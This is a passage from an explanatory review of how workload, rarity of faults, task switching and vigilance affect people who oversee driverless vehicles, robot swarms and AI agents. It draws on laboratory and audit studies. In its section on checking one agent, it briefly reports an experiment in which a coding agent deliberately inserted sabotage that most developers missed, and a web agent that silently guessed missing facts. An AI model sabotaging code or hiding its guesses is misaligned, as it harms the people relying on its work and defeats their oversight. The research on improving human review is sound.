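A falling detection rate could mean that sensitivity has dropped or that the criterion has become stricter. It could also mean that attention lapses more often, so the person is sometimes not judging the items at all. Breaks might help if lapses are the cause.

Researchers have disagreed about this since the 1960s. In 1977 John Swets, who helped develop signal detection theory, concluded that observers consistently adopted a stricter criterion over time but often lost no sensitivity. A meta-analysis by See and colleagues later suggested that losses of sensitivity were common. In 2016 Thomson, Besner and Smilek argued that many of these losses were an illusion caused by tasks that produce almost no false alarms.

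Suppose, as an invented example, that someone with a true d′ of 5 catches 90% of faults early in a watch. Their criterion then gets stricter by half a unit, and they catch 78%. Their true false-alarm rate starts at about one in 10,000 and falls from there, so an experimenter who tests 200 fault-free items each time will probably see no false alarms early or late. A rate of zero has no z value, so a common fix is to count half a false alarm, which gives a rate of 0.25%. Estimated d′ is then 1.28 + 2.81 = 4.09 early on and 0.78 + 2.81 = 3.59 later. Sensitivity appears to have fallen by half a unit, although only the criterion changed.

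Thomson and colleagues tested this by asking people to pick out words for four-legged animals. When some of the other words named animals without four legs, people often flagged these lures by mistake, so the researchers could measure false alarms properly. Comparing targets with lures, they found that people's criterion became stricter over time but their sensitivity did not fall. Fraulini and colleagues (2017), in *A critical examination of research theoretical underpinnings*, disputed the argument on theoretical and methodological grounds. Klein and Feltmate accept that low false-alarm rates can make sensitivity appear to decline when it hasn't, but they think Thomson and colleagues go too far in rejecting sensitivity losses altogether, partly because they passed over much of the older literature.

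A better method is to vary how obvious the signals are and plot how often people report them at each level, which gives an S-shaped curve. A stricter criterion moves the curve sideways, and lower sensitivity makes it flatter. Lapses of attention lower its top, because an inattentive person misses even the most obvious signals. McCarley and Yamani (2021), in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, compared these curves for the first and last parts of a visual task in 99 young adults and found evidence of all three changes.

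The loss of sensitivity is the least reliable of the three effects. In *A hierarchical Bayesian analysis of psychometric curve changes in a vigilance task* (2021), an online replication, McCarley, Yamani and Gyles found decisive evidence for more lapses and strong evidence for a stricter criterion, but only weak evidence for lower sensitivity. *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate*, a commentary on the original study, reanalyzed data from 553 people who had done a different task, and found changes in criterion and lapses but none in sensitivity. It attributes the loss of sensitivity in McCarley and Yamani's participants to their having to keep a standard in memory, which faded. If that is right, reviewers who work from a remembered policy may be more likely to lose sensitivity than those who keep the policy beside them.

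McCarley has since argued for explicit computational models. *A Computational Cognitive Model of the Vigilance Decrement* (2025) criticizes the most popular theory, that watching uses up a limited mental resource, as vague and at best qualitative. Gyles, Yamani and McCarley had already built a model of this more explicit kind in *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*. Their participants imagined that they were cybersecurity officers. Every 1.5 seconds they saw four three-digit numbers and had to judge whether, taken together, these came from normal or malicious activity. In the model, the probability of flagging a set of numbers is

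P(flag) = (1 − φ) × Φ((R − κ) / τ) + φ × π

R is the average of the four numbers, κ is the person's cutoff, and τ is the amount of error in their mental estimate of the average. Φ converts the result to a probability using the normal curve. The person is inattentive with probability φ and, when inattentive, guesses "malicious" with probability π. A higher κ means a stricter criterion, a higher τ means lower sensitivity, and a higher φ means more lapses.

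The researchers analyzed data from 180 people over a 12-minute watch. The lapse rate rose from about 5% to 7%, and the share of lapses in which people guessed "malicious" fell from 70% to 56%. The cutoff didn't move, and people's estimates became slightly more accurate. The share of malicious activity they caught barely changed. If an attentive person catches 77% of cases, the change in lapses lowers the overall catch rate only from 76.7% (0.95 × 77% + 0.05 × 70%) to 75.5% (0.93 × 77% + 0.07 × 56%).

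*Modeling the Vigilance Decrement in a Two-Boundary Signal Detection Task* fitted a similar model to a clear fall in detections among people judging the position of a visual probe. According to the model, the fall came from a stricter criterion, lapses and changes in guessing.

Tasks with numbers are closer to document review than tasks with flashes and tones, but their results vary widely. Gyles and colleagues contrast their finding with an experiment by Claypoole and colleagues, also with digits, in which detections fell by about 35 percentage points from one six-minute block to the next. One difference is that 20% of the items in the Gyles experiment were malicious, whereas at most 2% of those in the Claypoole experiment were signals. The range of results is too wide to set a shift length for transcript reviewers, but it suggests that the rarity of faults matters a great deal.

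### Rare faults

In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner tested how the rarity of a target affects people's ability to find it. Volunteers searched cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage and decided whether each contained a tool. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that they missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that trained radiologists and airport security officers also show this pattern, called the prevalence effect.

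Most of the change is in the criterion. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, the criterion was stricter by 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect, while sensitivity did not reliably change. The true shift is probably smaller, because the smaller studies had the most extreme results, which can happen when journals favor striking findings. Caruso and colleagues also left out more than half of the eligible comparisons because the original papers did not report enough data.

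People also search less thoroughly when they expect to find nothing. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes experiments in which people looked at fewer of the objects in each image when targets were rare, and decided more quickly that nothing was there. A transcript reviewer who rarely finds faults could similarly skim, and miss one that appears late in a long transcript.

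Suppose the invented reviewer from earlier, who missed 20% of faults and raised a false alarm on 5.1% of sound transcripts, was tested in a training exercise where half the transcripts were faulty. If only 1% of real transcripts are faulty, and the criterion shifts by the 0.95 units that Wolfe and colleagues' miss rates imply when sensitivity stays constant, the reviewer would miss about 54% of faults and raise a false alarm on only 0.5% of sound transcripts. A manager who looked only at false alarms would think the reviewer had improved.

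Wolfe and colleagues did not vary the number of systems, their diversity or the volume, but covering more systems can change the prevalence of faults. Suppose a reviewer reads 100 transcripts a day from one unreliable agent, and 10 are faulty. If 80 of the 100 now come from four reliable agents with one fault per thousand transcripts, prevalence falls from 10% to about 2%. The reviewer might start to miss a larger share of faults because they are rarer, and their manager might blame the number of agents. An experiment on coverage would have to keep the share of faults constant to separate the effect of coverage from that of prevalence.

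The prevalence effect does not appear in every experiment, and the main reason seems to be whether participants get feedback. Caruso and colleagues found a much larger criterion shift in studies where people learned after every image whether they had been right. When targets are rare, nearly all of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. In two recent sets of experiments, one on spotting road hazards and the other on identifying cancerous blood cells, the effect appeared only with feedback. The blood-cell experiments included experts as well as novices.

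Without feedback, people may instead become more likely to flag items as faults become rarer. In 2018 Levari and colleagues reported experiments in which people sorted one item at a time while one category gradually became rare. In one experiment, people read short research proposals and decided whether to allow them. As clearly unethical proposals became less common, people began to reject ambiguous ones they would earlier have accepted. Judging proposals is much more like reviewing transcripts than searching an X-ray is. Many transcript reviewers probably get little feedback on what they pass, so they might respond to rare faults with more false alarms rather than more misses. Nobody seems to have tested which happens with AI transcripts.

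Feedback is not always harmful either. In *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, sensitivity fell by 1.09 standard deviations over an 18-minute task without feedback, but by only 0.40 when participants received occasional reports on their performance. Such reports may help people stay attentive without constantly reminding them that faults are rare. Caruso and colleagues found that feedback given after a whole block of images had no reliable effect on the criterion, but only one publication had tested this.

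Most other remedies for the prevalence effect have not worked well. Fleck and Mitroff found that the effect disappeared when people could correct their previous answer, which suggested that many misses were slips by people used to pressing the "nothing there" key. But *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search* reports that later studies with harder tasks found only a marginal benefit. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including slower responses and two people searching together. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that worked was inserting short bursts of frequent targets with feedback, which is much like seeding faults, but this also increased false alarms.

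### Searching for two kinds of target at once

Airport screeners look for guns, knives and bombs in the same image. In *The Cost of Search for Multiple Targets* (2009), Tamaryn Menneer and colleagues tested whether people do worse when they search for two kinds of target together than when they search for each separately. Volunteers who were not professional screeners searched X-ray images of objects, each containing at most one target. They were less accurate when looking for both kinds, a difference known as the dual-target cost. It depended on how similar the two kinds of target were, and practice did not remove it.

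This experiment varies diversity more directly than any other in this section. If we count the kinds of target equally, D rises from 0 to 0.5 while the images stay the same. People probably do worse with two kinds of target because they use a target's color to decide where to look, and color guides them less well when the two kinds differ in color. In eye-tracking experiments by the same group, people searching for two colors looked more often at objects that matched neither.

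A reviewer who reads transcripts for both data theft and sabotage might have a similar problem, because the two have different warning signs. But a reader cannot use color to skip to the suspicious parts, and usually works through the text in order. The effect could be smaller for that reason, or larger because the reader must remember two sets of rules. Menneer and colleagues also varied what people were looking for, whereas a reviewer with five agents may be looking for the same misconduct in all of them.

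When two people search separately, each for one kind of target, every image gets two looks, so the extra accuracy requires extra labor. The fair comparison for a manager is between two people who each search all the transcripts for one kind of fault and two people who each search half of them for both, with the same total hours.

### Moving from one task to another

A reviewer with a varied assignment also has to change tasks. Robert Rogers and Stephen Monsell measured the effect of this in *Costs of a Predictable Switch Between Simple Cognitive Tasks* (1995). University students saw pairs of characters, such as G7, and switched every two trials between judging whether the letter was a vowel or a consonant and judging whether the digit was odd or even. They were slower and made more errors on the first trial after each switch. The delay, known as the task-switching cost, was around a fifth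 of a second when the two tasks could interfere with each other.

Students always knew which task came next, so the researchers could test whether preparation helped. Giving them about 0.6 seconds to prepare cut the slowdown from switching tasks by roughly half. Doubling that to 1.2 seconds made little further difference, perhaps because people can't finish changing tasks until they see the next item.

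This experiment varies the order of the work. Students judged the same kinds of item throughout, and the experiment compares trials that followed a change of task with trials that did not. The measured delay, a fifth of a second per change, would be trivial for a reviewer. Someone who read 120 transcripts a day and changed task at every one would lose 24 seconds. They would probably lose more time remembering what an unfamiliar agent was supposed to be doing, a delay that Olsen and Wood included in their model of interaction time. Letters and digits require no such background, so these experiments can't measure that delay.

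Sophie Leroy's experiments last longer and use more realistic work. In *Why Is It So Hard to Do My Work?* (2009), she had people work on a word puzzle and then switch to another task, which in one experiment was assessing job applicants from their résumés. Some finished the puzzle before switching and others did not. She measured how quickly they recognized words related to the puzzle to see whether they were still thinking about it, and called these lingering thoughts attention residue. People who had left the first task unfinished found it harder to move on and did worse on the second. People moved on most completely when they had finished the first task under time pressure; finishing alone was not enough.

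Assessing résumés is the closest of these tasks to transcript review, since it involves reading several documents, remembering details and reaching a judgment. But everyone in the comparison switched once between two tasks. Leroy varied how the first task ended, so the experiment doesn't show whether people with five tasks do worse than people with two. The result supports a narrower concern, that wide coverage may leave a reviewer with more unfinished cases. In later experiments, Leroy and Theresa Glomb found that people interrupted mid-task did better on the next task if they first wrote a brief note about where they had stopped and what they would do when they returned. By the same reasoning, a reviewer who reaches a verdict on each transcript before opening the next should be less distracted by earlier cases than one with five investigations open, even if both cover the same five agents.

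## Experiments with one person supervising several machines

In experiments with driverless vehicles and robots, unlike in the vigilance and search experiments, participants are responsible for machines. One person supervises several, and the experimenter can choose how many. Experiments with AI agents are newer and mostly measure how well people check one agent's work.

### Watching three to nine driverless vehicles

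*Overloaded, underloaded or in control* (Bogg and Birrell, 2025) reports an experiment at Coventry University in which 24 people watched simulated driverless vehicles in a suburb modeled on Coventry. Each person did four 15-minute trials, with three, five, seven and nine vehicles. Their only job was to notice when a vehicle might need human help and hand it to an imaginary remote operator. In most earlier experiments, people also had to deal with the problem, and estimates of how many vehicles or robots one person could supervise ranged from two to 12.

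Bogg and Birrell (2026) describe the task in more detail in *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*. A 50-inch screen showed one video per vehicle. The vehicles stopped occasionally, for about 20 seconds on average, at traffic lights, in congestion or to let passengers in and out. About once every ten minutes, each vehicle also made a longer stop, designed to make the participant consider calling for help. In these cases the vehicle asked for assistance, stayed put after the light turned green, or stopped without giving a reason. Participants could see a timer for each stationary vehicle and a short message explaining why it had stopped.

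People were most aware of what was going on when they supervised five vehicles, and they monitored best with five to seven. They did not do significantly worse with nine, although Bogg and Birrell recommend that number only for temporary surges. With three, they tended to micromanage, misjudging situations and handing over vehicles that didn't need it.

People monitored better with five to seven vehicles than with three, which would not be expected if wider coverage simply wore them down. Larger fleets also gave them more to handle, with one of the longer stops coming about every 67 seconds for a supervisor of nine vehicles, compared with every 3 minutes 20 seconds for a supervisor of three. The videos were smaller too, because they all had to fit on one screen. The vehicles were all of the same kind and did the same job, so variety played no part in the result.

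Too much spare attention is a likely reason people did poorly with three vehicles. The longer a vehicle stood still, the more likely people were to intervene, whether or not it needed help (the correlation was 0.83). Stops for passengers lasted 45 seconds on average and accounted for 54% of all needless interventions. Someone with three vehicles can watch the whole stop and grow increasingly doubtful, while someone with nine has probably looked away. Bogg and Birrell did not test this explanation directly, because they analyzed the length of stops across all four fleet sizes together. But it fits what Crandall and Cummings saw when people had only a few robots.

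Whether five vehicles are better than three also depends on how much harm each kind of error does. A needless handover wastes a remote operator's time and holds up passengers. In a safety review of AI agents, a needless second look may do little harm compared with a missed act of sabotage. A manager might then give each reviewer fewer agents and accept the extra false alarms, provided that those reviewers also missed less.

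Another part of the experiment shows how easily a supervisor's criterion can shift. Normally the border of a vehicle's video turned amber once the vehicle had been still for ten seconds. In each trial, Bogg and Birrell left out this alert for one vehicle's final stop. They expected people to miss more of the vehicles that needed help. Instead, people called for help more often, both at the stops designed to prompt a call and at those they should have ignored. A rise in both suggests a more lenient criterion, not better judgment. The amber border had apparently reassured people that the vehicle was aware of its situation. (The missing alert always came at the end of a trial, which may also have affected the result.)

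The figure of five to seven may not apply outside this experiment. Most vigilance decrements take longer than the 15 minutes of a trial to develop fully, so the experiment can't show how many vehicles someone could watch for a whole shift. Bogg and Birrell chose their sample size to detect a small to medium effect, and could have missed a slight decline at nine vehicles. The vehicles also signaled when to step in. People gave assistance 92% of the time when a vehicle asked for it, and held back 94% of the time when it didn't. An AI agent that is concealing something will not ask for help, so the result is a better guide to how many agents' requests one person can handle than to how many agents they can check for hidden misconduct.

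### Two vehicles, four requests and a hundred robots

Shoffner and Feng (2024), in *Simultaneous Remote Monitoring of Multiple Automated Vehicles*, compared monitoring one simulated vehicle with monitoring two. People detected failures about as accurately with two, but their workload was higher. This can happen because people with spare capacity can maintain their accuracy by working harder. A manager who measured only accuracy would miss the added workload, which leaves less capacity for a third vehicle.

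Supervision is much harder when the person also has to solve the problem. In *Introducing ROADS* (Colley, Westhauser and colleagues, 2025), 23 people guided simulated vehicles through road works. Between one and four vehicles needed help at the same moment, and the participant had 120 seconds to get all of them through. People could handle several requests at once, but they performed worse. The software allowed up to seven vehicles, but in pilot tests four were already highly demanding.

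In this experiment, the number of requests changed along with the number of vehicles, so a person had two minutes for a single request but an average of 30 seconds for each of four. People resolved the fewest requests when they had to draw the route by dragging the mouse, which took at least ten inputs per vehicle at the standard zoom. Choosing among routes that the system proposed took at least three. With four vehicles, drawing therefore required an input every three seconds, and choosing required one every ten seconds.

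At the other extreme are trials run by DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. DARPA's *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment* (2021) describes a program to develop swarms of air and ground robots for small infantry units, with six field experiments from 2017 onwards. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, studied one team at the last of these, in November 2021, and their answer is yes. (This is the roboticist Julie Adams, not the Adams who ran the air-defense experiment in 1963.)

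The commander wore a virtual-reality headset that showed a model of the training site, a mock town. Before each mission, the team prepared a plan in several phases, which the commander could start one at a time. The commander could also order tactics, such as surveying the outside of a building. Software then chose nearby robots with the right equipment, and the robots planned their own routes. When an aircraft's battery ran low, another could take its place automatically. Oregon State University quotes Adams comparing the commander to a quarterback who picks a play and makes small adjustments.

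A commander of a hundred robots therefore had fewer than a hundred separate things to supervise. One published picture of the display shows a count of 49 aircraft and 20 ground vehicles, and another shows a list of five tactics in progress. For a commander, following five tactics is more like supervising five machines than 69.

The software also hid much of the swarm's diversity. If we count aircraft and ground vehicles as two kinds, 49 of one and 20 of the other give D = 0.41. The swarm also included several models of aircraft. But for an outdoor survey, the software selected aircraft by where their cameras pointed, regardless of model, so the commander seldom had to think about the differences. A company could similarly try putting every AI agent's records in the same format. That would make the records easier to read, but reviewers would still have to learn how each kind of agent tends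 to fail.

Adams and colleagues estimated the commanders' workload from wearable sensors and other measurements. Of the 12,181 estimates, 3.2% were above the overload threshold. At one estimate every five seconds, that is about half an hour out of 17 hours. The commanders completed their missions, often in difficult conditions.

This is weak evidence about what an ordinary supervisor could do. The study had only two commanders, who had both helped develop the system and used its interface for three to eight hours a week. The workload model was trained on a different supervision task, and the visual part of the estimate came from a standard model instead of a measurement. Other people on the ground changed batteries and reactivated aircraft that simulated enemies had disabled. The team did not run the same missions with 10 or 50 robots for comparison, or measure how many robot errors the commanders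 overlooked.

### Why the estimates range from two to a hundred

These studies gave people quite different jobs:

| Study | Machines per person | What the person did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoffner and Feng | 1 or 2 vehicles | Detected failures | Similar accuracy, higher workload |
| Colley and colleagues | 1 to 4 vehicles needing help at once | Guided each vehicle | Possible, but performance declined |
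| *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* | 3 to 9 vehicles | Spotted vehicles needing help and handed them over | Best at 5 to 7 |
| Adams and colleagues | About 100 robots | Gave orders to groups | Missions completed, rarely overloaded |

Much of the range follows from how long each machine occupies its supervisor. Suppose each vehicle needs help once every ten minutes, and it takes 15 seconds to notice the problem and hand the vehicle over. Nine vehicles then take up 135 seconds of every 600. If the same person must also spend two minutes guiding the vehicle, each one takes 135 seconds, and nine would need 1,215 seconds of work in every 600. One person could keep up with only four, and would not be watching the other three while guiding one. (The 15 seconds and two minutes are invented.)

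The limit rises again when the machines are more autonomous. If each vehicle needed those 135 seconds only once an hour, one person could serve 26. Like the fan-out formula, this calculation leaves out problems the supervisor fails to see.

A company therefore can't apply a figure such as "seven per person" from these experiments to AI agents. It would first need to know how often its agents need attention, how long each case takes, and whether the reviewer who finds a problem also has to fix it. An agent that works alone for two hours may still be hard to supervise, because it could produce two hours of work that someone has to read.

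Intervention also matters when a company divides the work among its staff. In the Coventry arrangement, one person monitors while others intervene, so a difficult case doesn't interrupt the monitoring. Most software developers who use AI agents have to monitor and intervene themselves.

### Developers running several coding agents

Long, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ParallelPilot*, studied developers at Microsoft who run several coding agents at once, starting with interviews of 14 who did so regularly. Eight usually ran three sessions, and most ran between two and four. The most they had ever run at once was typically between three and eight, though one described handing small, separate jobs to 20 sessions in the cloud. The participants were enthusiasts recruited for their experience, so the figures do not describe developers in general.

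The developers had trouble keeping track of their agents. One returned to a session and could not remember what they had told the agent to do. Others discovered that an agent had been waiting for an answer. They most often missed errors and requests for clarification, which needed the quickest response. This failure differs from approving bad code because the developer would have known what to do but did not notice that the agent needed attention.

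Long and colleagues built a tool, ParallelPilot, to help. It works out which tasks depend on each other or would change the same file, proposes which agent should do what, records each session, and shows on a dashboard which agents need attention. They tested it with 16 other developers, who each worked on two small software projects for up to 20 minutes. Each developer used ParallelPilot for one project and ordinary tools for the other, and the researchers varied the order. A project had six tickets, or small pieces of work. Some tickets were independent, while others affected the same file or depended on each other. These were the average results:

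| Measure | Ordinary tools | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets completed, out of six | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tickets completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Mental effort of tracking agents (1 to 7) | 4.63 | 2.75 |
| Noticed when agents finished or needed help (1 to 7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Felt in control of the agents (1 to 7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Interventions redirected the agent successfully (1 to 7) | 3.94 | 4.13 |

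The improvements in the first five rows were statistically significant, but those in the last two were not. Developers completed tickets 63% faster and ran about one more agent at a time, but they did not report being much better at correcting an agent that had gone wrong. When asked which setup made it easier to verify the agents' output, nine developers saw no difference, four preferred ParallelPilot and three preferred their ordinary tools.

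The researchers assigned the tool, but each developer decided how many agents to run, so the experiment did not test the effect of adding agents. The tool proposed three agents by default, which may account for much of the increase in agents. To isolate the effect of number, the researchers would have had to tell some developers to use two agents and others to use five, with the same tickets and tools.

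The larger gap is that the researchers did not measure how many faults got through or ask participants to review the code. They confirmed only that each ticket reported as complete had produced a change in the code. If a developer completes 63% more tickets in an hour and spends no more time on review, the review time for each ticket falls by 39%. A tool that helps people run more agents could therefore reduce the scrutiny each piece of work receives, even while the developers feel less burdened.

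Some comments are consistent with this. One developer said the plan encouraged them to keep moving forward, and that they were less likely to ask follow-up questions or inspect the work deeply. Two others said that when they worked as usual, each switch between sessions made them reconstruct what the agent had been doing, which helped them remember it. Rogers and Monsell found that switching tasks takes time and causes errors. But the effort of getting back into a task may also help a developer understand it, so removing that effort could leave them less prepared to correct an agent.

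In the first of three studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), participants also ran three tasks at once. Twelve employees of a large technology company used a web-browsing agent to order a pizza, collect recipes and compare the cost of aquarium tickets with annual passes. Of the 31 attempts that did not run out of time or hit technical faults, 16 ended with a wrong result.

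The aquarium task caused the most trouble, with ten wrong results out of 12. In six attempts the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it, and only three participants noticed. The agent also assumed that the family did not live in Washington State, whose residents could get a different price. Only two people noticed, one because the agent prompted them and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. More might have noticed if they had been running only one task, but nobody did the tasks separately for comparison.

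### Checking the work of one agent

In their other two studies, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues gave participants one finished task at a time and asked whether the agent's answer was correct. Participants didn't have to follow several agents, so these studies show how well people review when their coverage is as narrow as possible.

The second study compared three ways of summarizing the agent's trace, the record of its steps. People caught 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the process, 52% with a text summary linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between displays, so differences in difficulty may explain some of this. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had followed a reasonable process. This may be why the flowchart did worst, since a process can look reasonable in outline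 even if the agent made a mistake in one step.

The researchers then built a new display around the list of requirements and assumptions and linked each item to the relevant part of the trace. Twelve new participants judged eight answers each, four with the original display and four with the new one. Half the answers were wrong. Participants could search the web and had about five minutes per answer.

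When people found an error, they found it faster with the new display, in 230 seconds on average instead of 271. Overall accuracy hardly changed, rising from 72.9% to 77.1%, or two more correct judgments out of 48. The published accuracy rates and average ratings imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, and that accuracy rose because they rejected two sound answers with the original display and none with the new one.

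Confidence did change when people accepted a wrong answer, averaging 3.6 out of 7 with the original display and 4.8 with the new one. A likely reason is that the new display repeated the agent's mistakes. If the trace wrongly recorded that the agent had met a requirement, the display showed a green check mark beside it. With only 12 participants, the estimates of these differences are imprecise, but they are a reason not to treat a reviewer's confidence as a sign of a good review.

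The time saved would not let a reviewer cover much more either. The average time per answer, including answers where people found no error, fell only from 233 to 221 seconds. A reviewer could judge about 5% more answers in the same time, and would still miss almost half of the wrong ones.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) examined what people do before they miss a fault. They asked 36 people to complete six short programming tasks with one coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it had a silent defect, meaning it passed the automatic checks but broke one requirement. In the remaining two it failed the checks, and a comment explained the problem. The researchers told participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

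Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 65 of the 71 cases they did some checking beyond what the task required, but they often ran the wrong checks. For example, one task was to calculate what a customer owed, and the agent's code ignored refunds. Running the supplied example again would not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the answer should be zero.

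People produced evidence that could have exposed the defect in only 35 cases. They misread that evidence five times and recognized the defect 30 times, but failed to fix it in four of those 30 cases. They fixed the remaining two defects without such a test. Most misses therefore happened before there was any evidence to judge. This looks more like low sensitivity than a strict criterion, so telling reviewers what to test would help more than telling them to flag more.

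Participants' confidence was again misleading. They rated it 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where a defect remained. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more useful, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. Of the 16 people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other, 10 said they had been more thorough on the one they fixed.

People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed a silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed one. This suggests that a reviewer with too little time per item would miss more defects. But part of the difference exists because anyone who found a defect then had to spend time fixing it.

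More skilled programmers also fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the pattern is relevant to the variety of systems one person covers. A reviewer who takes on more kinds of agents will probably have to judge some work in fields where they are closer to a beginner.

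Participants in the study fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came immediately after a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when the agent completed one task correctly in between. This is the study's most interesting result for wide coverage, but also its least certain. The failure may have made people more careful, and a single success may have relaxed them again.

The second figure comes from six people. On its own, 1 out of 11 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 41%. The defects also varied in difficulty, with people fixing one 8% of the time and another 75% of the time, although the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for this. Across all the silent defects, people did no better on those that came after a visible failure than on those that came before one. Dissanayake and colleagues call the evidence suggestive.

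Participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first three tasks and 51% in the last three. In between, the researchers showed them how their first solutions had done. Some participants said that learning of a missed defect made them check more carefully. But everyone had also had more practice by then, and everyone saw their results, so the experiment can't separate the effect of feedback from the effect of practice.

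Even with one agent to check, participants missed 11 of 24 wrong answers in the Microsoft-led study and left 43 of 71 silent defects unfixed in *Looks Fine to Me*. The researchers chose these errors to be hard to spot, so the rates don't apply to everyday work. In an experiment described by Long and colleagues, of more than 100 developers working with a coding agent, 94% failed to detect the agent's deliberate sabotage, and 56% accepted malicious code even when a monitor warned them about it. Reducing the number of agents each person covers would not by itself stop reviewers from missing errors and sabotage.

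The number of agents could still affect how long a reviewer stays cautious after a failure. Suppose a reviewer checks five agents in turn, and one of them fails visibly. The reviewer will judge work from the other four before returning to the one that failed. If one sound result is enough to relax them, they may have lost their extra caution by then. But a reviewer with five agents also sees failures more often than a reviewer with one equally reliable agent, and a failure by one agent might make them more careful with all five. Dissanayake and colleagues used a single agent throughout, so their results can't show which effect would be larger.

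## Records of financial auditors and patent examiners

Financial auditors and patent examiners were checking other people's work long before anyone was checking AI agents. In many countries, each audit or patent carries the name of the person responsible, so researchers can work out what else that person was covering at the time. Some errors surface years later, when a company corrects its accounts or a court strikes down a patent. Volunteers in an experiment, by contrast, review for a few hours at most and usually look for faults that the researchers chose.

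Audit records are the better source on the number and diversity of systems a person covers, and patent records are the better source on the time available per item. An auditor returns to the same clients year after year, so a client is comparable to an AI system that someone supervises. A patent application is more like a single transcript, because the examiner spends about 19 hours on it, reaches a decision and moves on.

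The quality of both audits and patent examinations is hard to measure. Doxey, Mathews and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Audit Quality*, define audit quality as how free audited accounts are of material misstatements, meaning errors large enough to matter to investors. They also say that nobody expects an audit to catch everything. Researchers often count restatements, which are corrections a company makes to accounts its auditor had approved, but this count leaves out errors that the auditor missed and nobody discovered.

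The number of misstatements also depends on how often clients make serious errors. Suppose one auditor catches 80% of these errors and has clients who make one in 20% of years. Another catches only 60% but has clients who make one in 10% of years. Both leave 4% of accounts misstated, so they look equally good. False alarms are even harder to study, because an auditor's demand for a needless correction usually leaves no public trace.

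### Partners with many clients

The partner on an audit is the senior accountant responsible for it. *Busy Auditors, Partner-Client Tenure, and Audit Quality* (Gul, Ma and Lai, 2017) found that, among public companies in China from 2000 to 2009, partners with more public clients delivered lower-quality audits. The pattern was stronger when the partner had worked with the client for only a short time.

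The result on short relationships fits the idea that heavy workloads make audits worse. A partner who doesn't yet know a company needs more time to audit it properly, so a full schedule does the most harm there. But some companies change auditors because they disagreed with the previous one over the accounts. Clients also weren't assigned to these partners at random, and companies that want a lenient audit may seek out certain partners. Those partners would then have both many clients and poor results, even if their workload did no damage.

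Goodwin and Wu (2016), in *What is the Relationship Between Audit Partner Busyness and Audit Quality?*, argue that audit partners choose how many clients to take, and that a partner who chooses well stops before the work suffers. If so, busy partners need not do worse than others. Using Australian data from 1999 to 2010, they found no reliable link between a partner's number of clients and audit quality.

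Extra clients may still do harm. Suppose one partner can audit 12 companies well and another can audit six, and each takes that many. Both miss 5% of errors, so a researcher who compares them sees no effect of workload, because each has chosen a suitable load. If their firm then gives each of them three more clients, both may start to miss 10%.

Goodwin and Wu looked for a period when partners could not adjust their workloads so easily. Accounting scandals disrupted the Australian audit market between 2002 and 2004, and probably left many partners with a different workload from the one they would have chosen. During those years, partners with more clients were less likely to issue a first-time going-concern opinion, which is a warning that a company may not survive. This is better evidence of harm than the Chinese comparison, because an outside event changed the workloads. But the outcome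 is a weak measure of harm, because a partner who issues fewer of these warnings may be missing failing companies or may have healthier clients.

The equilibrium argument fits AI review better when reviewers choose their own load. A developer who decides whether to open another coding session is in roughly the same position as the Australian partners in a calm year. A safety team whose company keeps adding agents has less choice, so its position is probably closer to that of the partners in the scandal years.

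Choosing a workload well also requires knowing how good one's work is. An audit partner who misses a serious error may hear about it from a regulator, a court or an investor. People who check AI agents often never learn what they missed. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, most of those who left a defect in the code were confident in the result. A developer could therefore settle on too many agents without noticing any harm.

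### Large, new and troubled clients

An audit partner with many clients could have a lighter workload than one with few, because some clients take more work than others. The University of Oulu's *Audit partners' client portfolios and audit quality* (2025) summarizes a doctoral dissertation by Jenni Jääskö, who found that large clients and newly acquired ones add most to a partner's workload and can lower the quality of audits. Small clients that a partner already knew took much less time and effort. The drop in quality was most noticeable when the four biggest accounting firms audited small companies.

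Jääskö's result on new clients agrees with Gul and colleagues' finding on short relationships. For AI review, it implies that a company should count a newly deployed agent as a larger addition to a reviewer's load than another copy of an agent the reviewer has followed for a year. It also implies that frequently reassigning systems would be costly, though Jääskö found that regularly rotating partners brought a fresh perspective without significant extra costs for clients.

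A familiar client can also suddenly need more attention. In *Distracted auditors, audit effort, and earnings quality*, Afzali, Afzali and Ittonen (2024) examined what happens to an audit office's healthy clients when some of its other clients are in financial trouble. Using data on listed US companies from 2000 to 2019, they calculated each year what share of an office's audit fees came from companies in the most financially distressed fifth. They then excluded those companies and analyzed the rest.

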